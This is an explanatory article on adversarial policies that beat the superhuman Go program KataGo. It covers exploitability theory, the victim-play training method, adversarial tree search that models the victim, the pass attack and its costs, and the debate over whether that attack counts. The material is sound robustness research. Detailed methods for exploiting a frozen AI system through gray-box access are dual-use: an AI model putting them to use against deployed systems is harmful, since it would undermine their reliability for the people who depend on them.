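# Adversarial policies against superhuman Go programs and attempts to patch them

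## How KataGo plays Go and how its strength is measured

KataGo is an open-source Go program that is stronger than any human player. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street published it in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts have since used it to practise and to analyse their games. In 2022 and 2023 a group of researchers trained other Go programs solely to beat it. Amateurs can defeat these programs, yet they win most of their games against KataGo by leading it into blunders an amateur would avoid. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reported the attacks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three ways of removing the weakness, and newly trained attackers overcame all three.

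### The rules and vocabulary of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black moving first. Stones do not move once placed. A group is a single stone or a set of stones of one colour connected along the grid lines (diagonals do not count), and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. A group with exactly one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

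A group is permanently safe from capture if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. If it has only one eye, the opponent can fill all its outside liberties and then capture it by playing in the eye. This doesn't work against two eyes, because a stone played in either one would have no liberties, while the group would still have a liberty in the other. Players call a group alive if it can survive whatever the opponent does, and dead if it cannot escape capture. Dead stones often stay on the board until the end of the game because using moves to remove them gains nothing. When two opposing groups without two eyes surround each other, the outcome can depend on which side fills the other's liberties first, and a player who miscounts by one liberty can lose the whole group.

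Sometimes a player captures a single stone and the opponent could immediately capture the capturing stone, restoring the previous board position. This is called a ko, and without a restriction the two captures could repeat forever. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so a player who wants to retake a ko must first play elsewhere and hope the opponent answers there.

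Computer Go needs rules that leave nothing to the players' judgement. *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) defines the whole game in ten short rules. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side then gets one point for every stone it has on the board and one for every empty point connected through empty points only to its own stones. White usually receives a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. Wang and colleagues set it at 6.5 points, and the half point rules out ties.

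Tromp-Taylor rules differ from human practice in how they treat dead stones. Suppose Black has walled off a corner of 30 points with one hopeless white stone inside it. Two humans would agree that the stone is dead, remove it, and give Black 30 points. Under the unmodified Tromp-Taylor rules, the stone stays and White gets a point for it, while the 29 empty points count for nobody because they connect to both colours. To get the 30 points, Black has to capture the stone before the game ends. KataGo's version of the rules removes enemy stones automatically, but only from areas that are provably safe. The rules document of KataGo (2021) calls a group pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row while its owner passed. Outside the provably safe areas, dead stones still count as if they were alive. Wang and colleagues used these modified rules in all their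 matches, and KataGo was trained under them, or close variants, throughout.

### The network and the search

KataGo picks its moves with a neural network and a search that runs the network many times. The network's inputs are the stones on the board, the last five moves, the rules being used and a few hand-made features, such as markers for stones with one, two or three liberties. Its outputs are called heads. The policy head assigns a probability to every possible move, which is a quick guess at the moves a longer analysis would favour. The value head estimates who will win. Other heads predict the final score and who will own each point, mainly because training on these finer targets speeds up learning.

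KataGo can play from the policy head alone, which is what "without search" means in the experiments. Normally it looks ahead with Monte-Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and replies from the current position. The tree grows one position at a time. The search starts at the current position and chooses one move after another until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position, runs the network on it, and averages the new value estimate into every position along the path. The number of positions KataGo adds before it commits to a move is its number of visits, the standard measure of search effort.

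At each level of the walk, as Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out, the search takes the move *c* with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average value of all the positions explored so far after that move, *P(c)* is the move's probability from the policy head, and *N(c)* is the number of times the search has visited it. The sum under the root is the total number of visits to all the alternatives. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits.

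Some invented numbers show the rule at work. Say the search has made 100 visits below the root, so that the square root is 10, and has tried three moves:

| Move | *V* | *P* | *N* | Second term | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.068 | 0.668 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.165 | 0.665 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.675 |

The next visit goes to C, which looks worst of the three so far, because a single visit is weak evidence. If the new visit also returns 0.40, the second term for C drops to about 0.18 and the search goes back to A. When the visits run out, the program chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one. In serious games it usually plays the most visited move, which here would be A.

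The same arithmetic shows how much the search depends on the policy head. If the remaining probability of 0.15 is spread over 150 other moves, each gets 0.001. For a move it has never tried, KataGo uses the value of the parent position minus a small penalty, here about 0.18. Because each of these moves has such a low probability, the search would need roughly 30,000 visits before the second term for one of them made up the gap to A. If only one of the 150 moves saves a large group, a search of ordinary length will not try it from this position.

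On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule with the signs reversed, so KataGo uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. This is reasonable against a similar player. The attackers' search instead uses a model of the victim to predict the victim's replies.

### Learning from games against itself

KataGo began with random play and no human games. It improves through self-play: the program plays both sides, and every game yields training data for both main heads. The result of the game is the target for the value head. For the policy head, the target is the distribution of visits at the end of each search. Since a search usually finds better moves than the policy head does unaided, a network that learns to imitate the search becomes a better guide for the next one, and the cycle repeats. Leaving out the additional heads, the quantity that training minimises is

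$$L = 1.5\,\log\frac{1}{\hat z} + \sum_m \pi_m \log\frac{1}{\hat\pi_m} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the value head for giving a low probability, ẑ, to the result that occurred. The second penalises the policy head when its probabilities π̂ differ from the search's π over the moves *m*. The last penalises large network weights θ.

A whole game gives only one result, so the value head benefits from many quick games, whereas the policy head benefits from long searches. Wu therefore gave a random quarter of turns a full search of 600 positions, later 1,000, and the rest a fast search of 100, later 200. Only the full searches entered the training data. Wu also mixed random noise into the policy at the root, with a weight of one quarter, to make the program try unfamiliar moves. Even so, the data come from games between two players with the same habits, so they will contain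 hardly any positions of a type that neither side ever steers towards.

KataGo's original training run took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting network was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of DeepMind's AlphaZero that Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) described in *ELF OpenGo*, and took about a fiftieth of the computation to train. Volunteers later continued the training on their own machines. The first attacks targeted the strongest network available in June 2022, which had been trained on about 57 million games using at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100). Wang and colleagues estimated the GPU-days by scaling up the documented 6,730 GPU-days of an earlier stage by the growth in training data, assuming that later data took at least as much computation to generate.

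### How strong is "superhuman"?

Go players compare strength on the Elo scale, where only differences between ratings matter. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. In one of Wu's matches, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with both programs at 1,600 visits, a result that corresponds to a 69-point lead.

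Nobody has tested the June 2022 network in a formal match series against the world's best players at a range of visit counts, so Wang and colleagues worked out its rating through a chain of comparisons with other programs. That chain depends on one set of games against humans. In 2018 a prototype of ELF OpenGo played five games against each of four professionals, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, and won all twenty. It searched about 80,000 visits per move in under 50 seconds, while the humans had unlimited time.

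From that record, Wang and colleagues assumed that the ELF OpenGo prototype would beat the strongest living player at least nine times in ten. They therefore rated it 4245, which is 400 points above the top human rating of 3845. The final version is about 150 points stronger, so they rated it 4395, and they gave the original KataGo network the same rating at 80,000 visits. Reducing that network's search to 1,600 visits lowers its rating by about 834 points. The June 2022 network without any search won only 27 of 3,200 games against this reduced version, which puts it another 823 points lower. Its estimated rating is therefore about 2738, the level of a weak professional.

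Search adds strength quickly. With 8 visits, the June 2022 network gains about 325 points and reaches 3063, within the world's top 500. With 512 visits, it gains 1762 points and reaches 4500, more than 600 points above the best human. Linear interpolation between those two estimates, with visits on a logarithmic scale, gives roughly 4020 at 128 visits. This fits Wang and colleagues' judgement that the network is superhuman beyond 128 visits. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold at 64 visits for a later network, from December 2023.

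Twenty wins out of twenty only support a win rate of at least 83 percent against those four players, while the chain assumes 90 percent against the very best. Using 83 percent instead would lower every rating in the chain by about 120 points, which still leaves the network at 512 visits far above any human. Rankings on the online server KGS provide a separate check on the low end of the chain. Bots running a marginally weaker KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th there, alongside players from the European top 100. Those rankings are rough, since people play less carefully online, some cheat by using programs, and anyone can play a bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses.

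The chain also assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A is stronger than C by the sum of the two margins. Without this assumption, games between programs would be little guide to games against people. Tian and colleagues had already noticed that self-play ratings can be misleading. A new network gains points whenever it beats its immediate predecessor, regardless of how it would do against older ones. During one stretch of ELF OpenGo's training, the self-play rating kept climbing while a rating based on a full tournament among the versions fell. Assuming transitivity probably causes little error among programs that learned in similar ways, but that is no reason to assume it for an opponent trained only to beat KataGo.

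Even in its twenty wins, ELF OpenGo's estimate of its chances sometimes dropped suddenly after it mishandled a tactical sequence, but the professionals could not hold on to the advantage. An Elo rating averages over such lapses because it measures average-case performance, which is how a program does against the opponents and positions it usually meets. A program can be rated 600 points above every human even if no one has measured its worst-case performance, which is how it does against the opponent best able to exploit its mistakes.

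## What it means to exploit a player stronger than oneself

In game theory, exploitability measures a player's worst-case performance. It depends only on how well the most damaging opponent does against that player, however weak that opponent is against everyone else.

### Value, best response and exploitability

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Let *u*(σ, τ) be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy σ against an opponent who uses τ, with a win worth +1 and a loss −1. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, so KataGo with 4,096 visits is one strategy and the same network without search is another. The value of the game is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

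$$v = \max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\tau}\; u(\sigma,\tau)$$

Because the half point in komi rules out ties, one colour must win under perfect play. If two perfect players take each colour equally often, each wins half the games, and the value of the game is 0.

A best response to σ is a strategy that earns the most against σ. The exploitability of σ is the amount by which a best response beats the value of the game:

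$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau}\; u(\tau,\sigma) - v$$

Rock-paper-scissors also has a value of 0. Suppose one player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 per round. No other strategy does better against the first player, whose exploitability is therefore 0.25. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because scissors beats it every time, yet it beats the less exploitable player on average.

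To find an exact best response to KataGo, one would have to work through a game with about 10^172 possible positions, which is out of the question. A lower bound is much easier to get. The maximum in the formula covers every possible strategy, so it is at least as large as the payoff of any single adversary α that someone has trained. An adversary that wins a fraction *p* of its games earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average. With a value of 0, this gives

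$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma) \;\ge\; u(\alpha,\sigma) - v \;=\; 2p - 1$$

The best-known adversary of Wang and colleagues won 97 percent of its games against the June 2022 network with 4,096 visits, so that victim's exploitability is at least 0.94. An attack that wins half its games or fewer is not evidence about exploitability either way, because there may be a better attack that nobody has found.

### Why self-play should remove exploits

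There is a respectable argument that a program like KataGo shouldn't be so exploitable. It starts from the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, so its exploitability is zero. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium. In one of them, fictitious play, each player repeatedly computes an exact best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In rock-paper-scissors, these averages approach one third for each option, the only unexploitable mix. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play can cycle endlessly in games with hidden information, such as poker, but provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, as in Go.

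In practical terms, the argument is that self-play should remove easy exploits early in training. If KataGo finds a trick that beats itself, the trick wins games and training reinforces it. Because the same network also plays the other side, training reinforces the defence too. The remaining mistakes should be ones that only a very strong player can punish.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle, where styles of play counter each other. It narrows towards perfect play, where skill decides nearly everything and results are almost transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A almost always beats C. If this is right, self-play may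 cycle through the same strategies early in training but should make steady progress later.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies of intermediate strength, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Each strategy uses its early moves to send its opponent an identity number and read the opponent's. Both then look up in a fixed table which of them should win, and the designated loser throws the game. These strategies are artificial, and no sensible player would use them, so the proof leaves open whether there are cycles among strong players.

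### Where the argument can fail

In fictitious play, a learner responds to the average of all past play. A learner that responds only to its latest version can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts with rock, it learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, but after three rounds the learner is back where it began. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues pointed out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that this kind of self-play works only if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. They showed that any symmetric zero-sum game can be split into a transitive part, in which a single rating per player explains the results, and a cyclic part, in which each player's wins and losses cancel out. Elo ratings capture only the transitive part.

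Unlike rock-paper-scissors, Go has a perfect way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are possible only among imperfect players, but every existing program is imperfect. The convergence proofs give little assurance about these programs because they describe a learner only in the limit, after it has explored everything that matters.

Incomplete exploration causes trouble even without cycling. If two players have only tried rock and paper, both settle on paper and neither discovers that scissors beats it. They are in a local equilibrium, where no change they are likely to try would help, although a bigger one would. Tseng and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with KataGo, since an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking gives a program little reason to explore.

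The spinning-top argument is also vulnerable to players nobody has seen yet. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the stronger player. As Balduzzi and colleagues noted, a player who seems inferior to another may always belong to a cycle whose other members are still unknown. Czarnecki and colleagues tested their hypothesis on about 1,000 players per game, generated by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. None of these players had trained to beat a specific opponent, and the Go board they examined closely was only 3 by 3. This is decent evidence about ordinary players of small games, but weak evidence about purpose-built adversaries on a full board. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves expected cycles to affect training algorithms more than people, because a learning algorithm that looks for something to beat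 a given opponent may find a very weak strategy that happens to do so.

Wang and colleagues found a cycle that spans almost the whole range of playing strength, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues sort players into clusters by computing the equilibrium mix over all of them, putting everyone who appears in the mix into the top cluster, and repeating the process with the rest. Given only these three players, this method would put them all in the top cluster.

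### Telling an exploit from better play

A high win rate does not prove that the winner has exploited anything. A program rated about 604 Elo points above KataGo would also win 97 percent of its games against it, simply by playing better Go, and would give the same exploitability bound of 0.94. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for non-transitivity, a pattern of results that differences in strength alone could not explain: the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats strong humans, and amateurs beat the adversary.

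One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both of their main adversaries. The stronger one lost to the novice by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put this adversary on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because it chose its moves by predicting that its human opponents would play like the June 2022 network without search, which they did not. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed much, since their attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo. In any case, a player that needs an accurate model of one particular opponent to win is not strong in the usual sense.

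The effort an attack takes also matters, because every Go program must have some weakness. Suppose a program always plays the same move in the same position. A best response playing the colour that wins under perfect play beats it every time. A best response playing the other colour also wins every time if it can lead the program into even one game-losing mistake, since the same moves will produce the same mistake again. The program's exploitability is therefore either 0 or 1, and it is 1 unless the program is practically perfect. KataGo's play has some randomness, so this doesn't apply to it exactly, but exploitability alone clearly cannot distinguish a solid program from a fragile one, so we also need to know how hard the weakness is to find. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked the computing time an adversary needed for training and for play, alongside its win rate. Tracking computing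 time also rules out the trivial attack of training KataGo for longer than the victim, or letting it search more deeply.

How much effort an attack takes depends on what the attacker can do, which security researchers call the threat model. In the Go experiments, the adversary plays as an ordinary opponent and makes only legal moves. The attacker has gray-box access, which means they can run the victim's network on any input but cannot see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. With an open-source program like KataGo, an attacker could also read the weights, so the experiments understate what is possible.

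The victim's weights also stay frozen throughout, which helps the attacker a great deal. A human who lost the same way three times would try something else. Against an opponent that never changes, the two-player game turns into a single-player problem:

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha) = T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

Here *T* gives the next state from the current state *s* and the moves of both sides, and π_ν is the victim's fixed way of choosing its move *a*_ν. Because the victim is fixed, it is part of the adversary's environment, like the rules. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for a best response by trial and error, with a reward for winning.

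### Earlier attacks on trained players

This formulation comes from *Adversarial Policies* (2019), in which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots. They chose zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task such as driving. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the runner by self-play. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3 percent as many time steps as the runner's training took. They saw only the runner's actions, which is less than gray-box access.

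The new blocker never stands up. It drops to the ground and lies in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86 percent of its games, compared with 47 percent for the normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner now lost more often to the normal blocker, 78 percent of the time, but won 99 percent of its games against the contorted one. The contorted blocker had evidently been winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of their games, so strange behavior alone did not explain the result.

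Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate to around 10 percent. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and got a new blocker that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner. But these robots were far below human ability and did not plan ahead. In such games a slight disturbance of the victim's movements can be enough to make it fall, so it was unclear whether a superhuman program that used search would be vulnerable in the same way.

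Earlier work on poker had estimated exploitability with a shallow search and hand-made, poker-specific rules. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2022) replaced the rules with a learned best response, trained much like AlphaZero except that its search used the opponent's own policy to predict the opponent's moves. In Go, the learned response beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and in 65 percent when it used 800 visits. These win rates mean the replica's exploitability was at least 0.80 without search and 0.30 with it.

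This victim's strength is uncertain because the replica is proprietary and has no record against humans. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating at 800 visits by comparing it with weaker programs of known strength. Their estimates ranged from 3174, around the world's top 300, to 3813, just below the best human, depending on which program they started from. A separate comparison through older versions of AlphaGo placed it slightly above the champion Lee Sedol. The result therefore shows that search at this level does not prevent exploitation, but not that a clearly superhuman player is exploitable.

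*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a different method of attacking KataGo. The researchers took positions from existing games and added one or two stones that didn't change who was winning or what the best move was. They used a strong version of KataGo, with 800 visits, to check that each stone was worth no more than a pass, and tested whether the added stones made the target program choose a losing move. In one example, KataGo with 50 visits had been about to kill a large white group. With two pointless stones on the board, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the group live.

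Adding two stones was enough to make KataGo without search choose a losing move at some point in each of 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. With 50 visits, the same attack worked in 13 games, or 68 percent. (The abstract gives 58 percent, which in the detailed results is the rate for badly misjudging the chances of winning.) Wang and colleagues consider the June 2022 network superhuman at about 128 visits, well above 50. Three amateur players checked 100 examples sampled from all the experiments and quickly recognised 90 percent of the added stones as meaningless. They could confirm every losing move by a program without search, but only 70 percent of those by programs with search, whose mistakes were subtler.

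Wang and colleagues object that no real opponent could carry out this attack. When the attacker adds a stone of each colour, one of them belongs to KataGo, and an attacker who could really choose KataGo's moves could make it resign instead. The network's input also includes the last five moves, so it shows KataGo having just chosen to play a pointless stone. This history evidently matters, because the success rate of the one-stone attack on KataGo without search fell from 84 to 58 percent when Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output over two orderings of the recent moves.

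Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they could find bad positions but had no systematic way to steer a game into them. They suggested training an agent to do this against one particular program. They knew that Wang and colleagues had already tried this, but still called the problem open because that first adversary won only if dead stones left on the board counted as alive.

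## Training an adversary against a frozen program, and the first attack it found

Wang and colleagues also began with a position that KataGo misplays. Team member Michael Dennis had devised one by hand, and it gave the group the idea for the project. In the example they published, Black is to move and can win by following a rule simple enough for a beginner. Whenever White plays between two of Black's disconnected groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any other pair. Once all the groups are connected, Black has surrounded a large white group and can capture it. When KataGo played both sides, it often lost as Black, probably because a single missed reply in the long sequence loses the game. But no real opponent would allow that position to arise, so to win actual games the attackers needed a player that could lead KataGo into mistakes with ordinary moves.

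### Victim-play and the curriculum

The method reuses most of KataGo's training program but replaces self-play with victim-play, in which the adversary plays against the frozen victim and trains only on data from its own turns. If it also trained on the victim's turns, it would learn to imitate the program it is supposed to beat.

The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels (features each layer computes at every point of the board), while the June 2022 network has 40 blocks with 256 channels. One run of the adversary's network takes about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations, compared with about 33 billion for the larger one. Wang and colleagues started the adversary from random weights because copying the victim's weights would have broken their rule of gray-box access, and because they wanted the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo.

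A network with random weights loses nearly every game against a strong program, so it can learn little from the results alone. KataGo's extra heads predict the final score and who owns each point. These differ even among lost games, so the network could still learn something about Go from them. A curriculum, which is a series of opponents that get harder as the learner improves, also helped. KataGo's developers publish networks from its entire training history, so Wang and colleagues could begin with a weaker one and move to a stronger one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold.

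Their first adversary faced six networks in turn, all without search. The earliest came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the last was the June 2022 network. The adversary moved to the next network each time it won more than half its games. They later trained a second adversary on a curriculum of 28 stages. It began with a much weaker network and then faced ten more, ending with the June 2022 network, still without search. The victim's search then grew step by step from 2 visits to 131,072, and the threshold for moving on rose to 75 percent. Timbers and colleagues had also increased their victim's search budget in stages, but had not varied the network.

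For this curriculum, the attacker needs earlier versions of the victim as well as gray-box access to the final one. If a company kept those earlier versions private, an attacker would have to find other easy opponents to start with.

The adversary used 600 visits per move in training, about the same as KataGo. A little over a third of its games were on the full 19-by-19 board, and the rest were on smaller boards, down to 7 by 7. Wang and colleagues left out the handicap games and random komi changes used in KataGo's training, which make KataGo more useful as a teacher but don't help an attack.

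### Searching with a model of the victim

An ordinary search can undervalue a good trap. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent plays the one correct reply, in which case it loses. If KataGo's usual search finds that reply, it scores the trap as if the opponent will play it, which gives a value close to zero. But if the victim plays without search and its policy head gives that reply a probability of only 5 percent, the trap works 95 percent of the time.

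Adversarial Monte-Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS, takes the victim's habits into account by using a different rule on each side's turns. Let *x* be the position that the search has reached and *c* a position one move later. The search picks the next step as follows:

$$
c =
\begin{cases}
\displaystyle\arg\max_{c}\; \tilde V(c) + \alpha\, P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\tilde S(x)-1}}{1+\tilde S(c)} & \text{if the adversary is to move at } x,\\[2ex]
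\text{a random draw from } \pi_\nu(\cdot\mid x) & \text{if the victim is to move at } x.
\end{cases}
$$

The first line is KataGo's own rule with the adversary's policy *P*, and the constant α sets how much the search explores. The important change is in the second line, where the search draws the victim's moves from the victim's policy head, π_ν, instead of looking for the replies that would hurt the adversary most.

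The tildes mark a smaller change, which is to leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move. *S̃* counts the remaining positions in the part of the tree that starts at a given position, and *Ṽ* averages their value estimates. The adversary's network trains only on the adversary's turns, so its estimates for the victim's turns would be unreliable.

Wang and colleagues used three versions of this search, which differ in how they predict the victim's moves:

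| Version | Prediction of the victim's move | Runs of the victim's network per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S ("sample") | Drawn from the victim's policy head | 1 |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Drawn from the policy head's average over rotations and reflections of the board | Up to 8 |
| A-MCTS-R ("recursive") | Found by running the victim's own tree search | As many as the victim has visits |

KataGo averages over rotations and reflections by default, so A-MCTS-S++ matches it a little more closely than A-MCTS-S. Both treat the victim as if it played without search, so they underestimate a victim that does search. A-MCTS-R corrects this but needs far more computation. If the adversary makes 200 visits against a victim that makes 64, and the victim is to move in about half of the positions in the adversary's tree, choosing one move takes 100 × 64 + 100 = 6,500 runs of a network, compared with 200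 for A-MCTS-S. With a victim that makes 4,096 visits, it takes over 400,000. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversaries with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R mainly to measure how much a better model of the victim would help.

Simulating even part of the victim's search can help the adversary. The team collected five positions in which their second adversary, using A-MCTS-S++, had turned a winning game into a loss against a victim with a million visits. When the adversary simulated 100 visits of the victim's search at each of the victim's turns, it found a winning move in three of the five positions, and with 100,000 simulated visits it found one in all five. Simulating 100 visits adds roughly 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, far fewer than the victim's million.

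### What the training cost

Most of the computing time goes into generating games, and the time per game depends largely on how much the victim searches. The first adversary, called the pass adversary after its method of winning, trained only against victims that did not search. Its training took the equivalent of 12 days on a single Nvidia A6000, a newer chip than the V100. The second, the cyclic adversary, trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits and required about a hundred times as much computation.

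| Program | GPU-days | Training games | Share of KataGo's GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary | 20.4 | 91,800 | 0.13% |
| Cyclic adversary | 2,223 | 1.01 million | 14% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | at least 15,881 | 56.6 million | 100% |

The cyclic adversary played less than 2 percent as many games as KataGo had, but many of them took a lot of compute because of the victim's long searches. Since 15,881 GPU-days is a minimum for KataGo's training, the percentages in the last column are upper limits. Tseng and colleagues later re-estimated KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the cyclic adversary's compute to about 10 percent of KataGo's.

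The cyclic adversary was winning most of its games long before its training ended. Against the June 2022 network, patched against the first attack and playing with 4,096 visits, it won 64.6 percent of games after 750 GPU-days of training, or 4.7 percent of the compute originally estimated for training KataGo. After 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6 percent, it won 94 percent. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days raised this only to 95.7 percent, probably because most of that training was against victims that searched for longer.

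Even though these shares are small, an attack can still take a lot of compute, since 2,223 days on one chip is about six years. But almost anyone with a good graphics card could have trained the pass adversary, which makes it more surprising that KataGo's own training hadn't removed the weakness.

### The pass attack

The pass adversary claims one corner of the board and lets the victim take nearly everything else. It leaves a few stones scattered across the victim's area, most of which the victim could easily capture. When the victim passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, which ends the game.

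Some invented numbers show how this can win. Suppose each side has placed 47 stones. Black, the adversary, has used 35 of them to wall off a corner with 85 empty points inside, and its other 12 stones lie in White's area. That area also contains White's 47 stones and 182 empty points, which form one region touching stones of both colours. The two ways of scoring give very different results:

| | Black | White, with 6.5 points of komi | Result |
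|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans who agree that the 12 stones are dead | 120 | 247.5 | White wins by 127.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor rules, with the area not provably safe | 132 | 53.5 | Black wins by 78.5 |

White can avoid the risk of losing this way by capturing the 12 stones before passing. This doesn't lower White's score under area scoring, because a stone placed in one's own territory is worth the same point as the empty space it fills.

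With 600 visits, the pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the June 2022 network playing without search. Wang and colleagues examined the victim's evaluations in a separate sample of 250 games. The victim passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its final move in every game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

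The adversary's much smaller network predicted the scores of the same games far more accurately. At the adversary's second-to-last move, the mean squared error of its prediction was 3.18, while the victim's was 49,742. This means the adversary was typically off by about 2 points and the victim by about 220. Neural networks can therefore learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues think the victim failed because the games were so unlike anything in its self-play.

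Otherwise, the adversary plays Go terribly. The novice on the team beat it by 314.5 points in one game and 253.5 in another, on a board with 361 points, according to *Human games*, a set of game records from FAR AI, a research organisation where several of the team work.

The team also tested whether simpler programs could do as well as the trained adversary. A hand-written program that played random moves as near the edge of the board as it could won 45 percent of its games as White against the June 2022 network without search. The older network at the start of the curriculum, also without search, lost every game to a player that chose its moves at random. Most of these wins came from the komi, so the simple programs almost never won as Black, and none of them did well once the victim had 4 visits. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

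One of the researchers tried to copy the adversary's play by hand and failed against KataGo in the configuration used for the experiments, so the adversary may have been doing something subtler than its games suggest. The same researcher did beat a KataGo bot that played without search on the server KGS, by 18.5 points, but that bot had an optional setting switched on that makes it pass sooner as a courtesy to human opponents.

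The adversary became specialised to the network it trained against. At one stage of training, it won more than 90 percent of its games against both the June 2022 network and the older one, with both networks playing without search. As it continued to train against the June 2022 network, its win rate against the older one dropped to about 22 percent.

The attack is much weaker when the victim searches even a little. Using A-MCTS-S with 200 visits, the pass adversary won all 160 games when the June 2022 network played without search, but only 15.3 percent when the network had 8 visits. Giving the adversary more visits did not help. Switching to A-MCTS-R raised its win rate against 8 visits to 87.8 percent, but it won only 8 percent of games against 16 visits and could not exploit a victim with 32 or more.

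This is because the search uses the actual result instead of the value head's estimate once two passes have ended the game. As soon as the victim's search reaches its own pass followed by the adversary's pass, it scores that sequence as a certain loss. With only a handful of visits, the search may never reach it, because the victim's policy head gives the adversary's pass too low a probability.

### Did the pass attack count?

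Wang, Gleave and colleagues made the attack public in November 2022 in the first version of their paper, titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Many Go players looked at the final positions and concluded that KataGo had won. In the Online Go Server (OGS) forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player wrote that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset or whichever it is". Another pointed out that every ruleset on OGS includes a phase for removing dead stones, so the trick should gain nothing there. The person who started the thread would have loved to see a true attack on KataGo but wasn't sure one was possible.

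The reaction on the forum LessWrong was similar. In the thread *Adversarial policies beat professional level go AIs*, someone who plays a lot of Go wrote that calling this a successful attack "rings a bit hollow", because KataGo had correctly judged the adversary's stones to be dead. Another commenter thought KataGo deserved congratulations for playing the game its human users care about instead of a technical version of it. A third said one might as well call five stones in a row a win and then beat KataGo at that.

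These objections assume that KataGo lost under rules it had not learned. But KataGo trains under many rulesets, and one of the researchers explained on LessWrong that these included the one used in the matches. Adam Gleave, posting on Reddit as ARGleave, wrote that the team had not changed KataGo's scoring and that the original KataGo paper also used Tromp-Taylor rules for its evaluations.

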